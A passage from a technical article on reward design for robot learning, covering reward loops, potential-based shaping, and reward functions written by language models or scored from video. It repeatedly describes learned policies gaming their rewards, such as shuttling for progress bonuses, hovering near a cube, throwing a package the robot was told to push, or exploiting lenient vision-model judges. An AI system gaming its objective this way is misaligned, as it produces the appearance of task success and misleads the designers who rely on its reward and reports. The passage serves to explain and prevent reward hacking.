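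A cleaning robot that is rewarded for each new 10 cm square of floor can earn reward from errors in its estimated position. If the estimate drifts sideways by 1 cm for every metre driven, it is off by 10 cm after one trip up and down a 5 m lane, and the whole lane counts as new. The robot can therefore earn about half as much by driving over the same lane repeatedly as it would by covering fresh floor.

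Measurement errors can also create apparent progress without any movement. Suppose each reading of the distance to the marker has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the robot stands still, the measured distance falls in about half of the time steps. A reward that counts decreases in distance but ignores increases then gives the robot credit for 0.56 cm of progress per step on average, or 1.1 m over 200 steps. If the standard deviation is 1.8 cm, standing still earns as much as walking the 2 m to the marker. Real position estimates are usually smoother, so they would produce less false progress. A designer can measure the amount by logging the reward of a robot with its motors off.

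### Charging for retreat

Potential-based shaping is one way to prevent reward cycles, and Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Designers also use several simpler fixes. This table compares them for the walking robot, without discounting. The last column assumes the 1 cm measurement error.

| Reward | Walk 2 m to the marker | Shuttle for 200 steps | Stand still with noisy readings |
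|---|---|---|---|
| Approach only | 2 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Approach, minus an equal charge for retreat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge for retreat only | 0 | −5 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 the first time the robot reaches 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 m | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| New best distance only | 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The oldest of these ideas is to make the penalty for moving away from the goal equal to the reward for moving the same distance towards it. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes shaping in animal training as rewarding moves towards a feeding lever and penalizing moves away from it. The robot needs no extra memory, because the reward depends only on its current and previous positions. Errors in the measured positions also cancel when the rewards are added up, except for the difference between the first and last errors.

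With discounting, shuttling again has a small positive return, 0.02 compared with 1.66 for walking. Shuttling earns more if the penalty for retreating is smaller than the reward for approaching. If the penalty per metre is only 80% of the reward, shuttling earns a total of 1 m without discounting, instead of 0. A limit on the size of penalties can have the same effect. If the penalty is capped at 0.05 per step, a robot that backs away at 10 cm per step is penalized for only half of its retreat.

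A robot can also avoid an equal penalty for losing progress if the penalty applies only under certain conditions. Suppose the arm earns reward for moving the cube closer to a goal and loses the same amount for moving it away, but only while it is gripping the cube. It can carry the cube 20 cm towards the goal, let go, push it back with a closed hand without penalty, then pick it up and repeat. Applying the penalty whether or not the arm is gripping the cube removes this loophole.

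*Hierarchical Visual Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation in Densely Cluttered Scenes* (2023) uses a reward that a robot might earn without making lasting progress. The reward gives 1 for successfully picking and placing the next target object and 0.75 for a successful push, and it subtracts any loss of task progress. Undoing and repeating a placement yields no net gain only if the penalty for lost progress is at least 1. A push counts as successful if it lowers at least one object, so if the arm could raise an object again without losing task progress, it could collect the 0.75 repeatedly.

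A designer can go further and add only penalties. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a team that did this in a competition to make a simulated skeleton walk, after extra positive rewards led its learner to optimize "fake rewards". Added penalties can't increase the reward for moving back and forth. If the intended behaviour already earned the most reward and incurs none of the penalties, it still earns the most. But penalties for retreat don't encourage a robot to set off, because standing still avoids them too. The same team found that its learner settled on standing still under the competition's original reward, and had to multiply the penalty for not moving by eight.

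### Paying only once

Another fix is to give each bonus only once per episode. The program then has to record which bonuses the robot has collected, and the policy should receive this record as input. Otherwise, the policy can receive identical observations in situations that lead to different future rewards. For example, an arm next to a cube can earn the grasp bonus if it has not yet held the cube, but not if it has just put the cube down. In an experiment by Ng and colleagues that Klassen describes, a learner had to pick up numbered flags in order, and its state included the flags it had picked up so far. When there are only a few milestones, the record adds just one yes-or-no input for each.

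If the record resets whenever the simulator puts a fallen cube back on the table, the arm can keep earning the grasp bonus by repeatedly knocking the cube off and grasping it again. If the record tracks each object separately, the arm may delay the task by first grasping every object within reach, though it earns each object's bonus only once.

Some designers limit how often the rewarded event can happen instead of limiting the bonus. *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows a four-legged robot only one save per episode, and calculates its reward only when the ball is close. *Good Robot!* (2019), which trains an arm on tasks with several stages, resets the scene during training whenever progress reverses. This prevents the arm from undoing a stage and earning its reward again, but it also removes any chance to practise recovering from the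 mistake.

Capping the total bonus is less strict. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) used simulated evolution to produce a soccer team. They rewarded players for getting nearer to the ball and for kicking it, but scaled each item to count for more than all the less important ones combined. Getting near the ball was worth at most a thousandth of a point and kicking it at most a hundredth, while each goal was worth a whole point, so no amount of kicking could make up for a goal. The team finished mid-table at RoboCup 1998, with one win, one loss and one draw. A robot can still waste time collecting a bonus until it reaches the cap, so the cap has to be small compared with the reward for the task.

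### Paying only for a new best distance

In the last row of the table, the robot gets a reward only when it comes closer to the marker than it has been before in the episode. The program stores the smallest distance so far and rewards the robot by the amount it improves on it. However the robot moves, the total can't exceed its starting distance of 2 m. Noise adds little, because an error counts only if it produces a new smallest distance. Over 200 readings with an error of 1 cm, the expected gain is about 3 cm.

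The policy has to observe the stored record as well as the current distance. Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the marker. If it has never been closer, it can still earn 1.5 m of progress. If it had reached 0.5 m before someone pushed it back, it can earn only 0.5 m and gets no reward for the first metre of its return. Without the record as an input, the algorithm's estimate of future reward falls between the two. Even with the record, a robot that has moved away from the marker gets no immediate reward for turning back towards it, which is when an unskilled robot needs guidance most.

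The record can also preserve credit for a position the robot could not hold. A legged robot that lunges forward and falls back keeps the reward for its closest point, whereas an equal penalty for retreat would cancel it. If the record resets when a new marker appears, a robot that can trigger new markers without reaching the old ones can start earning reward again from the full distance.

The reward at each step equals the decrease in the stored record. If the state includes the record, the reward is a difference between two state values and has the same form as potential-based shaping, apart from the discount factor.

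## Potential-based shaping: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

Charging a robot as much for retreating as it earns for approaching is a simple case of *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is, such as minus the distance to the marker. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

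F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. A poor potential can waste training time, but it can't make shuttling the best policy if the task reward doesn't already do so.

### Why the shaping reward cancels out

Let Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on be the potentials of the states the robot passes through. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

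(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ₀.

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once with the same power of γ, so only the first and last terms remain. In a task that never ends, the last term goes to zero as γᵀ shrinks, provided the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer makes the last term zero by setting the potential of terminal states to zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ₀, which doesn't depend on the robot's actions. The returns of all policies shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, even among suboptimal policies.

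In the earlier example, the bicycle receives a penalty of 1 per move, a reward of 100 for the final move into the goal and a bonus of 3 for each forward move, without discounting. Klassen repairs this reward scheme by assigning potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four states in the chain, so that each forward move still earns the bonus of 3 but each move back loses 3.

| | Task reward only | +3 forward | +3 forward, −3 back |
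|---|---|---|---|
| Ride from the first state to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Each extra move forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the potential, a detour costs exactly what it did before shaping.

The potential-based form is also necessary, in a limited sense. Parr's university lecture *Shaping* (2024) explains that any other kind of shaping reward changes the optimal policy in some environment, though not necessarily the designer's. For example, a robot that physically can't move backwards can't collect a one-sided progress bonus twice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising every reward change that preserves the optimal policies in a given task. A designer who knows the task well may therefore have other safe options, but potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge.

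### A wrong task reward stays wrong

The theorem guarantees that shaping does not change which policy is best under the task reward, so shaping cannot correct a mistake in the task reward itself. The walking robot that loses 1 per step and receives 50 at the marker gets its highest return by falling at once. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the marker, the robot starts 2 m away, and the potential is zero at every ending. Shaping then adds 2 to the return whether the robot falls, walks or stands still, so falling is still the best of the three.

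Popov and colleagues' flipped brick is another example. If the task reward increases with the height of the brick's underside, flipping the brick is as rewarding under any potential as it was without one. The designer also decides what counts as the task reward. If a per-step closeness reward of 1 − tanh(10d) stays in the task reward, the incentive to hover remains, however carefully the designer builds the rest.

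### Potentials at the end of an episode

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how the guarantee fails if terminal states keep their potentials. In the paper's example, a learner can enter one of two terminal states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the choice is between 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the learner prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting both terminal potentials to zero solves the problem. Leaving out the shaping reward on the final step does not, because the states just before the ending can have equally lopsided potentials.

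Robot code can easily give a terminal state a nonzero potential by mistake, because a program that calculates Φ from distance still does so when the robot has fallen. Suppose the walking robot lunges forward and falls 0.5 m from the marker at step 30. If the fallen state keeps its potential of −0.5, the shaping return is 2 − 0.99³⁰ × 0.5 = 1.63. A fall near the start would return almost nothing, so the shaping rewards the robot for falling closer to the marker. With a terminal potential of zero, both falls return 2, the same as reaching the marker, and only the task reward distinguishes these outcomes.

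Because the rule sets the final potential to zero, the last shaping reward is −Φ(s). A negative potential therefore produces a reward at every ending, including a fall, while a positive one produces a penalty, even for success. These final terms balance the earlier shaping rewards over a whole episode, but an untrained learner's estimates don't yet reflect this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives limits on the potential that keep the early signals from misleading the learner. If the only task reward comes at the goal and the learner's initial estimates are zero, the potential should lie between zero and the goal reward. The final step then gives a positive total reward at the goal and a negative one at any other ending.

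Time limits need separate treatment. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit, and Müller and Kudenko follow this rule. In one of their grid-world tests, where the potential was large and negative, some runs got stuck returning to a state where an earlier episode had timed out, because stopping there had given a large one-time reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, kept the normal potential at the time limit instead. In their 324-step episodes, this leaves an error of at most about 4% of the largest potential (0.99³²⁴). In a 200-step episode, the limit on the error would be about 13%.

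Whether the designer should keep the last state's potential or set it to zero depends on how the algorithm handles the time limit. If the algorithm estimates the reward the robot could have earned afterwards, the designer should keep the potential, because that estimate already includes a matching −Φ for the last state. If the algorithm treats the limit as a terminal state, it makes no such estimate, so the potential must be zero.

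### The discount factor and the price of standing still

When a robot stays where it is, its shaping reward is (γ − 1)Φ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is a penalty at every step equal to 1% of the potential's magnitude if the potential Φ is positive, or a bonus of the same size if it is negative.

If the arm's potential is 1 − tanh(10d), moving in from far away to 2 cm earns a shaping reward of about 0.80. Hovering there then reduces the reward by 0.008 per step. After discounting, these reductions total 0.70 over the next 200 steps, and if the arm hovers forever they reach 0.80, which cancels the reward for moving in.

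Because the walking robot's potential is negative, it earns 0.02 per step for standing 2 m from the marker. Over 200 steps, this adds up to 1.73 after discounting, less than the 2 it earns for walking to the marker. Without discounting, standing still earns 4.0, while walking there in 60 steps earns 2.6. A graph of undiscounted episode reward would therefore rank standing still above walking, even though the learner's discounted objective correctly favors walking.

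Shaping can also give small movements a reward of the wrong sign. Müller and Kudenko point out that with a positive potential, the robot is penalized for any increase in potential smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. At 2 cm from the cube, the arm is penalized unless it gets at least 0.8 mm closer in a step. With a negative potential, the walking robot 2 m from its marker can back away by up to 2 cm per step and still receive a positive shaping reward. These errors cancel over a full episode, but a cautious approach to a fragile object may consist entirely of such small steps.

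Dropping γ from the formula, which Parr mentions people sometimes do, avoids these problems but adds a reward that doesn't cancel. The difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the correct shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot in effect earns an extra 1% of the new state's potential at every step.

Whether this matters depends on the scale of the potential. If the arm's potential is 1 − tanh(10d) and holding the cube earns 1 per step, the extra reward for hovering at 2 cm is 0.008 per step, which is negligible. If the designer multiplies the potential by 100 to strengthen the signal, the extra reward becomes 0.80 per step, the same as the plain closeness reward that made hovering worthwhile.

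### What shaping does to learning

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly an algorithm will find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that for a learner that keeps a table of value estimates, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates. A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. The best guess is each state's value under the optimal policy, and a bad one can mislead the learner for a long time.

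Using the true state values as the potential doesn't always help. When Müller and Kudenko tried this on a 25 × 25 grid, the learner learned quickly if its own initial estimates were zero, but failed to learn within 100,000 steps if they were −1 or 1. In a pole-balancing task, they subtracted a constant from the potential of every non-terminal state. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but performance stayed close to zero. That may be because lowering the potential by 100 adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step and 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls.

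Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested these effects most directly, though in small grid worlds rather than on robots. On a 9 × 9 grid, the learner had to find the single gap in a line that crossed its path, then reach a goal in the opposite corner. The line was a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earned a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and episodes lasted at most 324 steps. The learner had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around itself.

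The experiments used PPO with the same settings throughout and changed only the reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both started at −1. A third version rewarded any increase in the straight-line potential but did not penalize a decrease. Each combination was run ten times for three million steps, for a total of 160 runs. The main comparisons were preregistered.

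None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned either task. In almost every test episode, the learner moved in a loop. An episode that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for the potential-based version of the same distance signal. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns at most 0.118 per round trip, or 6.4 over an episode, so the learner must have found loops that earn more. Even the two-cell loop is worth about 2.0 after discounting, roughly what the learner would get for reaching the goal.

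The results with the potentials depended heavily on how the designer measured distance. In the next table, "early deaths" means the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Reward in the lava task | Final success, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Final success, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 76% | 22.5% | 71% | 18.7% |
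| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% | 71% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% | 89% | 43.0% |
| One-sided bonus | 0% | 7.7% | – | – |

Without shaping, the learner mostly failed because it couldn't find the gap. The shortest-path potential led it there, and it learned faster with both views, although the difference from the goal reward alone was barely statistically significant for the larger view. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit. In the wall task with the larger view, the goal reward alone worked almost perfectly, so shaping could improve little.

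The early deaths happen because the potential is set to zero when an episode ends. With the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway along the route produced a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal produced 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the learner dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But an untrained policy has not yet learned this, and it died more than twice as often as without shaping. Adding a potential meant to keep the learner away from lava made no difference to how well it learned. For a physical robot that learns by trial and error, such deaths would be falls or collisions, and a guarantee about the final policy does little to rule out damage during training.

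One failure remains unexplained. In the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping learned the task. In the stuck runs, an episode that timed out earned a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77 before discounting, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. This looked like the effect of rewarding the agent for standing still far from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential, which turned that reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned.

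They suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. The potential depended on the whole map, but the learner saw only a small part of it, so it may have been unable to predict its shaping rewards. The software also rescaled rewards during training, which may have distorted the signal. The failure rate itself is also uncertain, because they used ten runs per condition and one set of algorithm settings.

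### Potentials for a running humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared direct and potential-based shaping. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds, controlling its ten leg joints and keeping its arms fixed. The basic reward covered speed, turning, effort and smoothness. They added three terms to this, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 m and tidy leg angles. In one version, the robot received these terms directly at every step. In the other, the terms served as potentials, so the robot received only the changes in their values. They ran each version, and the basic reward alone, ten times.

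Jeon and colleagues found that the potentials only marginally improved learning speed and final performance, as measured by the basic reward, but made results more consistent. The variance between runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with direct terms and 2.03 with the basic reward alone. The potentials were also much easier to tune. When the weight of each term was varied from a tenth to ten times its chosen value, performance changed far less with potentials than with direct terms. When the direct terms had large weights, the robot maintained its posture at the expense of running. The upright-torso term did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

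With the basic reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. If the theorem applied exactly, a potential could not have changed the best gait, so the inward legs were probably a local optimum. Jeon and colleagues think the posture helped the robot avoid falls early in training and then persisted.

The theorem didn't apply exactly, because they dropped γ from the shaping formula after finding that the correct version made training unstable. The resulting bias was small: their potentials added up to at most 6, so the robot in effect earned up to 0.06 extra per step, compared with up to 15 for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. They therefore found the practical benefits using a slightly incorrect version of the method, and it is unclear how much of the consistency would remain with the correct one.

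### Learned and changing potentials

A designer may not know a good potential in advance. The guarantee extends to potentials that change during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains in a review of such methods. The shaping reward must use the potential in force when the robot left a state and the one in force when it arrived at the next:

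γΦ(new)(s′) − Φ(old)(s).

The terms then cancel as before. But many algorithms store past experience and reuse it. If the software updates the arrival potential in a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the cancellation fails. Recalculating both with the latest potential is sound at any given moment, but the reward keeps changing during training, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the algorithm will learn from a changing reward.

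Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, recalculated both terms in this way. They showed pairs of camera images to a small vision-language model and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a neural network to predict the answers and used its output as the potential. They tested this on seven simulated arm tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave. The simulator gave a reward of 1 for every step in which the object was in its goal position.

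The answers were right between 48% and 75% of the time, while always choosing the same image would have been right 49.5% of the time. In the five tasks where the answers were better than chance, the arm learned faster than with the simulator's reward alone. In the other two, it improved slightly. Müller and Kudenko also trained arms with a similar model's output added directly to the reward, which interfered with learning in three of the seven tasks. In a separate test, they set the accuracy of the answers, and the arm still learned to open a door when every answer was wrong.

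This is good evidence that potentials limit the damage from bad guidance, although most comparisons used five runs each. The simulator also detected success without error. A real robot might also have to use a camera to detect success, and if the arm could trigger false detections, the potential would not help.

Other researchers have looked for safe shaping rewards that don't take the potential-based form. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep separate estimates of future task reward and future shaping reward. Their method adjusts the shaping reward only when it would make a worse action look better than a good one. This lets the total shaping reward depend on what the learner does, which potential-based shaping doesn't allow. They prove that the optimal policies don't change, assuming that the estimates are accurate and that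 the algorithm doesn't settle on a policy when a small change would clearly improve it.

The new method was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rewards so rare that learners need a bonus for exploring. Earlier methods for converting such bonuses to a safe form all did worse than the unconverted bonus. One of them adds bonuses throughout the episode and subtracts them all at the last step. Because of discounting, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a final penalty of about 23,000 when γ is 0.99. The learner never scored with this method. All versions of the new method did better than the earlier conversions, and the best one also beat the unconverted bonus. Nobody has yet shown the same on a robot, where the estimates may be less accurate.

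### Should every dense reward be a potential?

Jeon and colleagues observe that most successful robot systems have used direct rewards, and the rewards in robosuite, ManiSkill and Rudin and colleagues' walking software fit that description. Robotics is therefore an exception to Parr's remark to students that after the 1999 paper, "everybody changed how they do shaping". Jeon and colleagues nevertheless recommend potentials wherever possible. Converting a reward is easy because any reward that depends only on the robot's state can serve as the potential, and a designer who no longer has to balance a dozen weights saves a great deal of time.

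The older practice of using a direct reward also has advantages. It needs no special handling of endings, time limits or stored experience, whereas a mistake in handling any of these can void the guarantee of potential-based shaping. A direct reward is also easier to read on a graph, because a potential-based term stays near zero whether the robot is doing well or badly. If the designer has checked that the intended behaviour earns the most, a direct reward may cause no trouble. For example, MotrixLab's reward for a lifted cube is so large that an arm with even modest skill gains nothing by hovering.

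The more important reason is that many dense terms are requirements as well as guidance. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, the specified height was 0.60 m. The humanoid ran at an average height of 0.596 m when the height term was a direct reward and 0.639 m when the same term was a potential. The extra height is fine if the term was only there to help the robot learn to stay up, but not if the robot has to fit under a low ceiling.

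A reward for closeness to a cube is almost always meant to guide learning, because nobody wants the hand near the cube for its own sake. This makes closeness the clearest candidate for a potential function. Penalties on effort, impact and posture usually belong in the task reward, where they can still cause a robot to earn more reward by standing motionless or falling over than by doing the task.

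## Rewards written by language models or read from video

Designers usually develop a reward by trial and error, and each revision can introduce one of the faults described so far. AI models can now do much of this work. A language model can write the reward as code, or a vision model can score the robot directly from video.

### How a language model writes and revises a reward

*Eureka* (2023) introduced the search procedure that later systems build on. The designer supplies a description of the task, the simulator's code and a *fitness function*, which scores how well a trained policy does the task. The search then repeats four steps:

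1. The language model writes several reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. The fitness function scores the policies.
4. The language model receives feedback on the best reward function and writes a new batch.

The program returns the reward function with the highest score from any round. The search therefore optimises the fitness function, even though no single policy trains on it. With five rounds of eight candidates, any of the 40 reward functions could win because the policy trained on it exploits a loophole in the fitness function.

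*DrEureka* (2024), which extends the method to real robots, describes a related risk, although it argues from incentives rather than from a recorded case of exploitation. A simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to select reward functions without safety terms. Penalties added afterwards can make the robot overly cautious if they are too large. *DrEureka* instead prompts the language model to include safety terms, on the hypothesis that the model will balance them against the rest of the reward.

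### What reward statistics leave out

The language model can correct only the faults that show up in its feedback. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of Eureka whose feedback consisted of the success rate and the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward term.

The example arm's closeness reward is at its maximum whether the arm grips the cube or only lowers its open fingers around it. The reward statistics for the two policies are identical unless another term measures grip or height.

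The success rate separates these policies, because an arm with open fingers never lifts the cube. But an arm that drops the cube every time also has a success rate of zero, so the rate doesn't identify the cause of the failure. A high success rate can also hide a problem. If success means that a box reaches its destination, a robot that throws the box scores as well as one that pushes it.

### Adding a model that watches the robot

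Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent to give the language model this missing information. GPT-5 divides the written instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, it examines images from three runs of each policy, together with the reward values. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why. The program keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score. GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

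They compared the agent with Eureka on 12 ManiSkill tasks for a robot arm and 4 tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of whole-body tasks for a simulated humanoid. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same computing budget, with three runs per task.

| | Alignment, Reward Design Agent | Alignment, Eureka | Success, Reward Design Agent | Success, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
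| HumanoidBench | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Each benchmark's own check determines success. "Alignment" measures how closely the robot followed the instruction, as judged from video by GPT-4.1. The model rated each of five videos per policy four times, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Lee and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The difference was clearest in a task where the humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Eureka's policies succeeded in 95% of trials, but their alignment was only 0.28 because the robot threw the package. The Reward Design Agent had a similar problem at first. Its humanoid leaned its torso against the package, and an early version reached full success with an alignment of 0.30.

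GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely involved. It rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, then multiplied the rewards for moving the box by a two-hand contact score. In later rounds, alignment rose to 0.68, and the robot still succeeded every time.

This gate uses the lower of the two hands' scores, so one hand is not enough. However, the code infers contact from each hand's distance to the middle of the box's rear face instead of measuring force. Under the published formula, hands that touch the box 10 cm to either side of the middle score 0.60, and hands held 2 cm from the surface score 0.59. A humanoid could therefore satisfy the gate by hovering its hands near the box while pushing with its torso. The code also counts backward box speed as zero, so a robot that can drag the box back could earn the speed reward again by pushing it over the same ground.

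In the published example from before this revision, the box stopped just short of the goal. The robot leaned on it for almost 200 steps, until the episode ended, and kept collecting reward for closeness to the goal. This resembles the arm that waits beside its cube, but it could equally be a failure to learn precise placement, because there is no reference behaviour to compare it with.

Lee and colleagues then added the agent's components to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results over the package task and a task in which an arm plugs in a charger.

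| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Each round also starts from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A vision model also analyses the runs | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full agent, with subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Almost all of the gain in alignment comes from viewing the runs. The benefit of subtasks is less certain, because the full agent's success on the same two tasks averages only 0.84 in the main experiment.

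The alignment scores somewhat favour the agent. It selects rewards using one vision model's scores, and a second model from the same company evaluates the result, so the agent benefits from any errors the two models share. On the humanoid basketball task, GPT-4.1 gave the agent's policies the maximum alignment score of 1.00, although they never succeeded. Excluding that task reduces the agent's lead over Eureka in average HumanoidBench alignment from 0.23 to 0.14 (0.60 against 0.46). On a peg-insertion task, the agent did worse than Eureka, with an alignment of 0.50 against 0.88 and a success rate of 0.67 against 0.99.

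The package result is more convincing because anyone can see the difference between a thrown box and a pushed one. However, the search takes 240 to 360 hours on a GPU for a single HumanoidBench task, mostly because every candidate reward needs its own training run.

### Warnings based on reward and success

Wang and colleagues, who reported the learner that walked in circles to collect 0.02 per forward step, also tested feedback from short training runs on nine grid-world tasks and four simulated robot tasks, two for reaching and two for locomotion. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function, and a learner trained with it for a few hundred episodes. Simple rules then checked the results, and any warnings went to the language model, which could revise the reward up to three times before the full training run.

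Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the first drafts. One was *reward flooding*, in which small payments at every step outweigh the reward for the task. The other was code that misread the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to guide the learner. The rules looked for three patterns:

- **Possible exploitation:** the average episode reward is above 0.5, but the success rate is below 20%.
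- **Weak guidance:** the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
- **No progress:** the success rate has barely improved after more than 1,000 practice episodes. This rule never took effect in the grid worlds, where practice lasted only 500 episodes.

The next table gives the average success rates over ten runs on three of the grid-world tasks. In the first two, the learner must use a key to open a door. In the third, it must cross a grid without touching lava.

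| Task | No added reward | First draft | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Much of the improvement on the key tasks came from the prompt's general list of common faults, not from the specific warnings. When the language model received only the reward and success figures, the learner succeeded in 68.6% of DoorKey episodes and 11.5% of KeyCorridor episodes. Adding the list without the specific warnings raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%.

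In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues put the list and a full description of the environment in the prompt from the start. They tested three language models on the same two tasks, and none of the six differences between first drafts and revised rewards was statistically significant. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a good initial prompt rather than from revision.

The exploitation rule also gave false alarms. In a small test with three runs per version, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. High reward with little success can mean that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, but it can also occur when the learner is partway through learning from a sound dense reward. The rule also depends on the reward's scale, so dividing every reward by 100 could stop the rule from triggering, even though the best policy stays the same.

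The rule failed on the locomotion tasks, which have no test for success. The software recorded every episode as a failure, while average rewards were around 2,000, so the warning appeared in every round. In response, the language model removed reward terms that had been helping.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has stalled. This stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. A one-legged hopper trained with the standard reward scored 882, compared with 525 under the original revision process for the same length of training. Before applying such a rule to a walking robot, a designer has to define success, for example as distance covered.

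### Scoring a robot from video

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input. Given frames of a robot and a written instruction, it can estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. This method is attractive for real robots because the designer needs no reward formula or sensor on the cube. But the reward depends on how the scene looks to the camera. A gripper in front of the cube can cover the same part of the image as one holding it, which is how the simulated hand in OpenAI's experiment appeared to grasp its object.

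In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model classified at each step whether a robot had finished an assembly task, and the policy trained on those classifications alone. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The vision-language model had frequently classified the task as finished before it was.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared several such models on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. Each robot began with a random policy and had no other reward. For each task, the paper checked the model's highest progress estimate against the robot's highest true reward.

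When GPT-5 or Google's Gemini models supplied the reward, most failures combined high reported progress with low true reward, which indicates reward hacking. Robots trained with GPT-5 reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks, those trained with Gemini on 5, and those trained with SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues' own model, on 24. When SOLE-R1 failed, the cause was more often a score too flat or noisy to learn from. Every model received the same fixed prompts across tasks, so the general-purpose models might have done better with prompts written for each task.

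Schroeder and colleagues found that all the models repeatedly missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when the gripper was only close to an object or lined up with it. The last error can recreate the incentive to hover, even though nobody wrote a reward for closeness.

The choice of training videos affects how often this happens. Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 on successful demonstrations and altered versions of them. In simulation, they interrupted some demonstrations with random movements and calculated progress from the positions of the robot and the object. For real videos, they played some segments backwards and labelled them as lost progress. When they removed the failed and interrupted runs from the training data, reward hacking increased substantially. In a successful demonstration, a hand beside the object is always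 about to grasp it, so a model trained only on successes is unlikely to learn to give a hovering hand a lower score.

### How errors in the score turn into reward

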